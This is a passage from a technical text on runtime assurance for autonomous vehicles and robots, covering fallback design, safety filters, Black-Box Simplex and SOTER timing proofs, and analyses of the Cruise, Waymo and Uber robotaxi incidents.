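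The platoon has a similar limit. Its fallback can pull two neighbours together with a strength of at most 2. Suppose the disturbance pushes one end vehicle backwards and the other two forwards, each with strength w. The link to the end vehicle then has to supply 4w/3 to stop the gap from growing. At the assumed disturbance bound of 0.1, that is 0.13, well below the fallback's maximum. At a bound of 1.5, it is 2, the fallback's full strength, and the recoverable set is empty.

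Using a box to bound the states the system could reach can add to these losses. The box usually contains states that no real disturbance could produce, because two variables may not be able to take their worst values at the same time. The filter must allow for these states too, so it may intervene even when every state the system could actually reach is safe. A more exact shape would exclude some of the impossible states but take longer to compute.

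Larger bounds also make the monitor intervene more often. In the extreme case, the fallback is always in control. The developers also ran the fallback alone in the robot experiments, which gives an idea of the extra time and energy this would take. In the icy simulation, the fallback took 22% longer than the complete Real-DRL system and used 23% more energy. In the simulation by Cai and colleagues, both figures were about 31%.

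RSimplex reduces interventions by using two bounds. The uncertainty monitor uses a tight bound for the undamaged aircraft, while the fallback allows for the worst damage the designer considered. But the smaller ellipse depends on the larger bound from the start, so the untrusted controller has less room even when the aircraft is intact. A system could instead start with a large operating region and shrink it when conditions worsen. It would need a reliable runtime test of its model, and enough time to get back into the smaller region after the model fails that test.

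As with perception errors, measurements from one set of conditions do not establish the error bound for another. If engineers record acceleration errors of up to 0.2 m/s² during an hour's flight in calm weather, they still don't know how much more to allow for a gusty day, an ageing battery or a chipped propeller.

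## Robotaxi fallbacks that were unsafe or unavailable when used

A robotaxi has no driver on board, so its fallback is a manoeuvre that the car performs alone or after checking with remote staff. Two incidents in San Francisco show that such a fallback can fail even when the brakes, steering and computers all work. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. In December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stood in traffic during a power cut while their requests for help waited in a queue. Both designs assumed, as the proof of runtime assurance does, that the fallback can keep the car safe whatever state the car is in when the fallback takes over.

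### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody on board. Cruise (2024) later filed a technical analysis of the crash with California's Public Utilities Commission. The engineering firm Exponent wrote it for the company, using Cruise's data, and parts of the public version are blacked out. It gives this sequence, with times counted from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

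| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second |
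| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software's response to a collision depended on what the car had hit, where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

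The software located an impact from the object positions it had tracked just beforehand. The pedestrian was so close to the car that the LiDAR sensors used for tracking could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the adjacent lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and selected a pull-over instead of an emergency stop.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but its digital map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software did not accept the position as a stopping place and moved the car forward. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

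### A fallback that ran as designed

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. When choosing a response, the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it did not need to recognise the object as a person. Pulling over was the intended response to a side impact when the car was outside its permitted stopping area.

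Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or directly in front of it. In runtime assurance terms, the true state was outside the recoverable set of the pullover fallback but inside that of the stop-in-place fallback, since a car that had stopped on a city street could have stayed there. Having two fallbacks required a choice between them, and that choice relied on incorrect perception.

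In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) criticises the idea behind the pullover manoeuvre, which Cruise designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He points out that the risk need not be minimal, and argues that a car should not move after a collision until the software has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. He also recommends a brief wait for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved so soon after a collision.

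A check meant for a different problem triggered the second stop. The trapped pedestrian made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction that reduced the car's ability to drive. The check was a kind of assumption monitor because it tested whether the car was moving as it should. Its diagnosis was wrong, as on Qantas flight 72, where alarms that pointed to the wrong component left the real problem in place, but here stopping happened to be the right response. Koopman notes that without this stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

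Koopman advises readers to assume that the material Cruise commissioned presents the company as favourably as possible. This matters most when judging whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by braking earlier. The account of the pull-over is more credible because it counts against Cruise, and the recorded speeds and times support it.

### The recall and the software change

On 2 November 2023, Cruise reported a recall of 950 units of its driving system to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the official form dated 7 November, describes a defect that could make the car pull over when it should stay still after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in its path. An NHTSA investigation document repeats this description but attributes it to Cruise, so it does not independently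 confirm the cause.

The company changed the software that detects collisions and selects the response. It said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not explain how the new software distinguishes the cases. It had installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before driverless operations resumed.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles with the old software. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. One collision does not refute the estimate, but it fits the rate of one per 10 million miles better. A few million miles without such a collision would have proved little about the fallback, because hardly any of those miles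 would have tested it in this situation.

### Waymo cars at dark traffic signals

Waiting for remote staff, as Koopman recommends after a collision, also has risks. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across almost a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), other cars pulled over, and Waymo suspended service until Sunday evening.

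Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. However, a car may sometimes request confirmation before it proceeds. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion.

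Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and it reports that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo does not say how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many cars blocked traffic, so its figure of 7,000 successful crossings does not give a failure rate.

During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in groups. Afterwards it began updating the whole fleet's software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for the police and fire services.

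### Remote help that every car needs at once

The confirmation system depended on the assumption that only a few cars in the fleet would need help at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours, at unrelated times, and that each answer takes a staff member 30 seconds. The requests keep less than one person busy on average. With five people on duty, fewer than one request in 500 has to wait.

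If a power cut makes 300 of these cars send a request at about the same time, five people who together can answer ten requests a minute will take half an hour to reach the last car. To answer every car within a minute, the company would need 150 people on duty. Testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem, because each car would get its answer immediately.

Five staff can handle requests that arrive separately, but not the many that arrive together when traffic signals fail across a city. Redundant sensors have a similar weakness, since they give no protection against ice that affects all of them. Traffic can make the staff shortage worse, because a waiting car may block others, which then send their own requests.

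Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently. Before Waymo published its account, he suggested several possible causes, including lost wireless communication, cars rejecting advice, and poor management of requests that exceeded the staff's capacity. Waymo's mention of a backlog supports the last of these, but it doesn't show whether the system sorted the requests badly or received too many.

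Smith also proposes a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car arguably should not count as able to handle its own fallback if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Under this standard, a developer would have to consider where a car had stopped before treating the stop as a safe outcome.

Waymo's software update reduces the number of requests without relying on more staff. This is a sensible remedy for power cuts, but cars will now cross some intersections without the confirmation they would previously have requested. Waymo gives no figures on how often confirmations prevented a mistake, so the loss of safety is unknown. Another large event, such as an earthquake or a flood, could still produce many requests that the update does not cover.

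### What a fallback needs

The fallback must have a safe action available from every state in which the monitor may switch to it, along with the physical ability and outside resources to carry that action out. Cruise's car could have safely stayed still, but its software chose a different action. The car without brakes in the first section could not physically stop. Some of Waymo's cars relied on an outside answer that did not come in time.

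A plant model usually includes physical quantities such as position, speed and braking strength, but seldom the number of free staff members or parking spaces. If the fallback needs these, the system's ability to recover depends on them, so the monitor has to track them too. For example, a car could stop sending requests and park by the kerb once the expected wait exceeded a minute, but it would have to decide this before it entered the intersection.

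When machines share resources, a designer also can't check each machine separately. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone's safe plan might be to fly to the closest emergency landing site. If ten drones need to land at once and the site has room for three, each plan is safe by itself but the ten together are not. The designer can reserve a place for each drone in advance, which limits how many may fly, or give some drones a fallback that doesn't need the site.

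### When a safety filter has no permitted command

At every moment, a safety filter without a separate fallback needs a command that satisfies all its constraints. Uncertainty about the state can rule out every such command, as earlier examples showed, but two constraints can also conflict when the state is known exactly.

Take the car at 20 m/s, 35 m from the wall, with brakes that can deliver 8 m/s². The distance left over after braking is h₁ = 10 m. With γ = 1 per second, as before, the barrier condition limits the acceleration a to

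a ≤ 8 × (10/20 − 1) = −4 m/s².

The car must therefore brake at 4 m/s² or harder.

Now add a truck that follows 6 m behind at the same speed. To keep it from hitting the car, the designer requires that at the current closing speed w, contact is always at least 2 s away. With s for the gap, the second barrier function is

h₂ = s − 2w.

The closing speed is zero at first, so h₂ is 6 m. If the truck keeps its speed and the car brakes, w grows at the rate −a, and h₂ changes at the rate 2a. The barrier condition 2a ≥ −h₂ gives

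a ≥ −3 m/s².

The car may therefore brake at no more than 3 m/s². No acceleration satisfies both conditions, although both barrier functions are positive and the brakes could deliver either value. Testing each constraint alone would not reveal the problem, because each one permits some command.

The designer has to decide in advance what the filter does in such a case. If it passes on the untrusted controller's command, the car loses protection when it most needs it. Many filters instead relax one constraint by as little as possible. In the example, the filter could allow braking at 4 m/s² and accept a greater risk of being hit from behind. This always produces a command, but the guarantee no longer covers the relaxed constraint.

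Raising γ to 1.5 per second also makes a command available, because the first condition then requires braking of at least 2 m/s² and the second permits up to 4.5 m/s². But the truck is still 6 m behind, and if it never slows down, it will hit the car whatever the car does. The higher γ only delays the moment when no command satisfies both conditions.

A repair works only if it keeps the car out of states where the constraints conflict. The designer must show that from every permitted state, some command satisfies all constraints and leads to another permitted state. This shrinks the area in which the car may operate. A car that may never brake harder than 3 m/s² needs 67 m instead of 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, and it still depends on the truck slowing down too.

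*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that humanoid safety filters could fail in states that robots reached by doing ordinary permitted tasks.

### Black-Box Simplex

A system can avoid being left without a command by having a complete safe plan ready before it takes any new risk. Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues' design from the first section, does this by always storing one checked plan.

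The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a plan that starts with this command and continues with its own.
3. The monitor predicts what would happen if the system followed the plan and then repeated its last command forever. If the system would remain safe throughout, the new plan replaces the stored one. Otherwise the monitor keeps the stored plan.
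4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the system keeps repeating it.

For the car, suppose the steps are 0.1 s apart, the untrusted controller always proposes to hold 20 m/s, and the fallback always adds full braking to a standstill. At 28 m from the wall, the monitor accepts the plan because the car would be at 26 m after the first command and needs 25 m to stop. At 26 m, it rejects the next plan because braking would begin only at 24 m. The car instead follows the rest of the stored plan, which is full braking, and stops 1 m from the wall.

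The proof is by induction over these steps. The system starts with a plan that is safe forever. After it carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still safe from the new state. The monitor replaces a plan only with another that has passed the same test. The system therefore always has a safe plan, even if the untrusted controller and the fallback both fail. If a calculation takes too long, the monitor abandons it and the system continues with the stored plan.

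A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the untrusted controller would never control the system. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states that the untrusted controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe continuation possible, the fallback always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real components will rarely meet these conditions perfectly, so the system will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

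### Results with robots and aircraft

In the first case study, simulated robots stood on a circle of radius 10 and had to swap sides while staying at least 1.7 apart. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately weakened the controllers by stopping their calculations early. With seven robots, the fallback produced an unsafe plan at step 11. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals, and all the robots reached their targets without coming closer than 1.724 to each other.

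The second study simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, so larger groups were a good test of an unreliable fallback. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
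|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

Both systems were safe with four aircraft, but the aircraft took much larger detours when the networks were used alone. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

### Assumptions that remain

The theorem requires a correct monitor, which is harder to build than it may seem. Plans have a limited length, so the monitor needs a rule for what happens after a plan ends. In the robot study, the robots then keep their speed and direction, and the monitor checks that their lines of travel do not cross. This check does not guarantee the required separation of 1.7 units. If a fast robot follows a slower one on a parallel path 1 unit to the side, the lines never cross, but the robots pass only 1 unit apart. The same rule could therefore approve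 an unsafe plan in another setting, though this was unlikely to matter in the tested scenario because the fallback sent the robots outwards in different directions.

The plant model and the state estimate must also be right. In a simulation without disturbances, the fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, as required, with half a foot to spare. A slightly wrong prediction would have broken that limit, though not the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also tried a monitor that calculates every state the system could reach under bounded errors. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds, but the designer still has to supply the error bounds.

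Checking a plan would not by itself have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. Mehmood and colleagues give pulling over and stopping as an example of a safe plan for an autonomous car, and Cruise's car did essentially that. If the monitor's data placed the pedestrian beside the car, the monitor would have predicted that pulling over was harmless.

Both case studies used one monitor for the whole group, so it could detect conflicts between the machines' plans. This works only if every aircraft or robot receives and follows the same stored plan. If each machine checked only its own plan, ten drones could again choose the same landing site.

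The monitor also needs enough computing time. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If the same laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. When a check does not finish in time, the aircraft continue with the stored plan, which at the start of the test was to fly in circles forever. This keeps them apart until they run out of fuel, which the model does not include.

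## The Uber crash in Tempe: an intervention that came too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its brakes could have stopped it in about two seconds, but it never braked hard for her.

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system, still in development. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recorded data:

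| Time before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her about 107 m ahead, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
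| 2.6 s | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; system recognises an emergency and suppresses its response |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and system plans a gradual slowdown |
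| 0.02 s | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was slowing slightly in the last two seconds because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The system needed a series of positions to detect that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles followed their lanes, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore detected the danger only when she was already in front of the car. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

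### One second of deliberate inaction

Uber had capped the system's deceleration at 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could build up at 5 m/s³, so the system needed 1.4 s to reach full permitted braking. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits, the system classed the situation as an emergency and suppressed its planned braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

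This concern was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed needless braking, but a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind.

The rule for what happened after the one-second suppression was harder to justify. If the permitted braking could now prevent the collision, the system applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. But the suppression began only when the permitted braking was already insufficient, and a second later the car was closer. The system could therefore almost never brake hard for an obstacle that stayed in the car's path. The hard-braking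 option was useful mainly if the obstacle moved away or the first estimate had been wrong.

### What Uber expected of the operator

The operator was the fallback in an emergency. Uber expected her to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, recognise the hazard herself and take over. The system did not alert her when the suppression began, but only 0.2 s before impact, too late for anyone to respond by braking.

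The operator was looking down towards the centre console from about 6 s until about 1 s before impact. She had put her phone there, and it streamed a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB lists her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

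Uber had reasons to doubt that operators would always be attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked recordings from its in-car cameras. In autumn 2017 it also reduced the crew from two people to one. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and the NTSB cites research showing that they detect fewer failures as a system becomes more reliable.

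Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking could have served as another fallback, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked at 1.4 s. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

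Uber's design had a trigger condition and a fallback, so the timing requirement of runtime assurance applies to it, even though it was not a verified runtime assurance system. It used the same perception software to drive the car and to recognise emergencies, and the NTSB describes no proof that the operator could take over in time.

### The timing condition

The switching delay τ is the sum of five parts:

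τ = sampling interval + sensing and estimation lag + computation + communication + actuator response.

The full sampling interval counts toward the delay because a danger may arise just after a check. Estimation lag is the time the software needs to turn measurements into a usable position, speed or predicted path. Actuator response is the time until the brakes or motors produce their full effect. A high update rate does not guarantee a short delay, since software that delivers ten results a second may still be working on images that are half a second old.

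At each check, the monitor may leave the untrusted controller in charge only if every state that the system could reach within τ is still in the recoverable set. For a car that holds its speed v at distance d from an obstacle and can brake at b, the condition is

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b),

which gives

τ ≤ d/v − v/(2b).

The first term is the time to collision at constant speed. The second is half the car's stopping time, because a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed.

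Suppose a car has a sampling interval of 0.1 s, an estimation lag of 0.2 s, 0.05 s each for computation and communication, and an actuator response of 0.2 s, for a total delay of 0.6 s. At 44 mph (19.7 m/s), it travels about 12 m in that time, so it must react that much earlier than its braking distance alone would require.

### The time available at Tempe

Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. The table applies the timing condition to the recorded speeds. The last column uses Uber's limits, under which braking builds up slowly, with about the same effect as an extra delay of 0.7 s.

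| Time before impact | Distance to the impact point | Delay affordable with full braking | Delay affordable within Uber's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 107 m | 4.3 s | 3.3 s |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | 0.3 s | None |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | 0.1 s | None |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | None | None |

When the system recognised the emergency, the car could still have stopped just short of the pedestrian, but only if the brakes had reached full force within about a tenth of a second. No brake system responds much faster than that, and the recorded times are rounded to a tenth of a second. The one-second suppression of braking was about ten times the delay the situation allowed.

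The NTSB calculates that the car needed 2.1 s to stop from 44 mph, and puts the latest moment for a driver to brake at about 2 s before impact. That estimate is cautious, because a car braking at 0.92 g could begin about 1.1 s before impact and still stop in time, by the formula above.

Removing the suppression alone would not have prevented the collision. If the system had started braking within its limits 1.2 s before impact, the car would have reached the pedestrian's position at about 30 mph instead of 39 mph. If it could have braked at the full permitted 7 m/s² immediately, the speed would have been about 18 mph. A slower car would also have arrived later, and she might have moved further across by then.

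Most of the time was lost earlier. The system recognised the emergency 4.4 s after its first detection, longer than the 4.3 s available even with full braking. In the timing condition, this delay counts as estimation lag. It had no fixed upper limit because the system restarted its prediction every time it changed the classification. A designer who measured only the computer's processing time would have missed this lag.

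### How SOTER builds the delay into the monitor

A runtime assurance system can meet the timing condition by looking far enough ahead. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, builds this lookahead into every monitor. The programmer supplies an untrusted controller, a fallback, a safety requirement and a checking period Δ, and the framework generates the code that switches between the controller and the fallback.

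The monitor runs once every Δ and switches to the fallback if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. Looking ahead by only one Δ would cover the time until the next check, but if that check found danger, the robot might leave the safe set before the fallback ran. The second Δ gives the fallback time to run, because it must run at least once in every period.

The proof follows the robot from one check to the next:

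1. A check finds that the robot will stay safe for at least 2Δ, so the untrusted controller keeps control.
2. At the next check, one Δ later, at least one Δ of guaranteed safety remains.
3. If the monitor now detects danger, it switches, and the fallback runs before that time is up.
4. From then on the fallback keeps the robot in the safe set.

The last step works only if the fallback can keep the robot safe starting from any state in the set. The designer must therefore use the recoverable set in the calculation, even though SOTER calls it the safe set in its conditions.

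SOTER also limits when the untrusted controller can take over again. The fallback must first bring the robot into a smaller set of states, from which no controller could make it unsafe within 2Δ. This prevents an immediate switch back to the fallback.

With a period of 0.1 s, the monitor for the car approaching the wall must look 0.2 s ahead. At a steady 20 m/s, it would intervene 29 m from the wall, which is the braking distance of 25 m plus the 4 m the car travels in that time. With a period of 1 s, it would intervene at 65 m. Desai and colleagues leave the choice of Δ to the programmer and note that a large value keeps the cautious fallback in control over more of the workspace. A very small value can cause frequent switching.

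Monitors for different dangers can have different periods. Their drone's battery monitor used a longer period than its collision monitor because charge changes more slowly than position. It triggered a landing when the current charge, minus the most the drone could use in 2Δ, fell below the charge needed to land. This is the same timing condition, with battery charge in place of distance.

On a test course, the drone took 10 s with the untrusted controller alone, 14 s with SOTER and 24 s with the fallback alone. The untrusted controller could cause collisions when used alone. These tests assumed fixed, known obstacles, no wind and accurate state estimates.

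In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) connected a later version of the framework to the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for robots. In their case studies, the monitor checks the next Δ waypoints, or points along the planned route, rather than looking ahead by a length of time. Raising Δ from one to two kept a simulated drone further from the walls. But the time this provides depends on the drone's speed. If the waypoints are 2 m apart, looking two ahead gives a drone 4 s at 1 m/s and only 0.4 s at 10 m/s. Shivakumar and colleagues call the monitor's decision nearly instantaneous but give no measurements, so a designer cannot tell from the paper whether the look-ahead covers the switching delay.

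### Predicting reachable states before a deadline

Predicting where the robot will go takes computing time, which adds to the switching delay. The robot keeps moving during the calculation, so a slow prediction can come too late to be useful. The prediction should start from where the robot could be when the calculation ends rather than from its last measured position.

For their drone's collision monitor, Desai and colleagues calculated in advance the states from which the drone could hit an obstacle within 2Δ. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines calculations made before deployment and during operation. On an inverted pendulum with limited motor power, the combined method guaranteed recovery from a region more than twice as large as an earlier approach did. It also ran on small embedded processors, including Atmel AVR microcontrollers, and the paper describes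 this as the first real-time demonstration of its kind.

A reachability calculation can meet a fixed deadline by starting with a rough set that is certain to contain every reachable state, then refining it while time remains. If time runs out early, the monitor uses the rough set. This is still safe, but it may cause the monitor to intervene unnecessarily.

At the Tempe speed, a car travels nearly 11 m during the 0.54 s that Abate and Coogan's filter took on average, but only about 6 cm during the 3 ms of the later version by Llanes and colleagues. A proof can't rely on an average, though. If a calculation usually takes 3 ms but occasionally takes 50 ms, the designer must either allow for 50 ms or stop the calculation at a deadline and have a safe response ready, such as the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex.

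### When the fallback does not run on time

The proof of SOTER assumes that the monitor and the fallback run on schedule. On an ordinary operating system, they share the processor with other programs, which the system may run first. Desai and colleagues observed the effects of such delays in 104 hours of simulated drone flight covering about 1,500 km.

The fallback took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, and the untrusted controller was in control for more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had detected the danger and commanded the switch, but the operating system did not run the fallback soon enough. If the two counts do not overlap, as the wording suggests, nearly one in four necessary interventions came too late.

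The switching logic was correct, so checking only the monitor's decisions would have revealed nothing wrong. The theorem was still true, but the operating system had broken one of its conditions. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which gives urgent tasks guaranteed processor time, would prevent these crashes. That is plausible, but they left it to future work. Such a system would still need a correct limit on how long each task can take.

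A longer look-ahead would also allow for some lateness. If the operating system can delay the fallback by up to 0.3 s, the monitor can look ahead by 2Δ + 0.3 s, which requires another 6 m at 20 m/s. A longer look-ahead does not help if the lateness has no known limit. A separate hardware timer can cover that case by applying the brakes whenever the software fails to report on time, provided braking is safe at that moment.

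### Confirming a hazard takes time

Uber's one-second suppression was an extreme form of the common precaution of waiting for several measurements before acting. If a system needs n consecutive detections and takes a measurement every T seconds, confirmation adds (n − 1)T seconds to the switching delay.

Requiring several detections in a row before braking can greatly reduce needless braking. Suppose a detector reports a false obstacle in 1% of frames, independently, at ten frames a second. A system that reacts to every detection would brake needlessly about 360 times an hour. If it required three detections in a row, it would do so about once every 28 hours, but it would react to real obstacles 0.2 s later. Real false detections often last for several frames, so the actual benefit is smaller, as it was for the three-frame rule that Ganiuly and colleagues tested.

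Confirmation can also take longer than the formula predicts. If the detector recognises a real obstacle in 90% of frames, it recognises it in all of the first three only 73% of the time. Each missed frame restarts the count, so the delay has no upper limit, and a proof that needs a maximum value of τ no longer holds. The changing classifications at Tempe had a similar effect on the prediction of the pedestrian's path.

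A rule that tolerates gaps can restore the limit. Suppose the detector misses an obstacle in at most one of any four consecutive frames. A monitor that requires three detections among the last four frames will then always respond by the fourth frame, 0.3 s after the first. The designer has to justify the assumption about missed frames, but engineers can test it on recorded data.

A designer can also make the monitor look further ahead to allow time for confirmation. With a one-second confirmation, the car approaching the wall needs 45 m instead of 25 m, not counting other delays. But predictions further ahead are less certain, especially for pedestrians, so an earlier trigger produces more of the false alarms that confirmation is meant to prevent.

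Braking mildly while the system confirms the hazard eases this conflict. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² during the one second this takes, it needs about 37 m to stop instead of 45 m. A false alarm then slows the car by 3 m/s, which is annoying but much less dangerous than an emergency stop. Uber's system neither braked nor warned the operator during its second of suppression.

After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in stages and then removed it. Uber also allowed the system to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³, and kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking active. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 began braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact. The simulation covered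 only one case, and the developers already knew what had gone wrong in it.

Uber told the NTSB that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. But at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and it had changed other parts of the system at the same time. At 25 mph the car needs about 7 m to stop, compared with 21 m at 44 mph, so the system can wait until a hazard is much closer and easier to identify. Uber's result therefore does not show that the system could work without a confirmation delay at the speed of the Tempe crash.

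## An underwater vehicle and a taxiing aircraft that check their own assumptions

Uber's system reported no fault before the Tempe crash, although its predictions of the pedestrian's path were wrong for several seconds. An assumption monitor is meant to raise an alarm in such a case. The monitors described so far each covered one weak point, such as an oscillating sensor or an aircraft that responds differently after damage. Some researchers have tried a more general method, in which they list the assumptions of a safety proof and check each one while the system runs.

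### Two assumptions behind a pipeline inspection

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline to inspect it for cracks. A neural network steers the vehicle using measurements of its distance from the pipe and its heading relative to the pipe. The vehicle counts as safe if, for the next 30 seconds, it stays between 10 and 50 m from the pipe, the range of its side-looking sonar.

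Ruchkin and colleagues first verified a simplified model of the vehicle together with its neural network. They divided the possible positions and headings into small regions, and a computer checked for each region whether every path starting there would stay safe. The resulting proof has two assumptions:

- The vehicle's true position and heading lie in a region that passed the check.
- The vehicle moves, and its sensors respond, as the model predicts within stated limits.

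The vehicle cannot directly observe whether either assumption holds, so each monitor outputs a confidence, an estimate of the probability that its assumption is true. The state monitor keeps many guesses about the vehicle's position and heading, weights them by how well they fit the measurements, and outputs the share of the total weight that lies in verified regions. The model monitor tests statistically whether the model could have produced the last four observations.

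Such outputs are often too high or too low. When a calibrated monitor outputs 0.8, for example, its assumption holds in 80% of cases. Ruchkin and colleagues corrected each monitor with its own two constants, fitted to runs where they knew whether the assumption had held.

### Combining the two confidences

The guarantee needs both assumptions, so the simplest rule multiplies the confidences:

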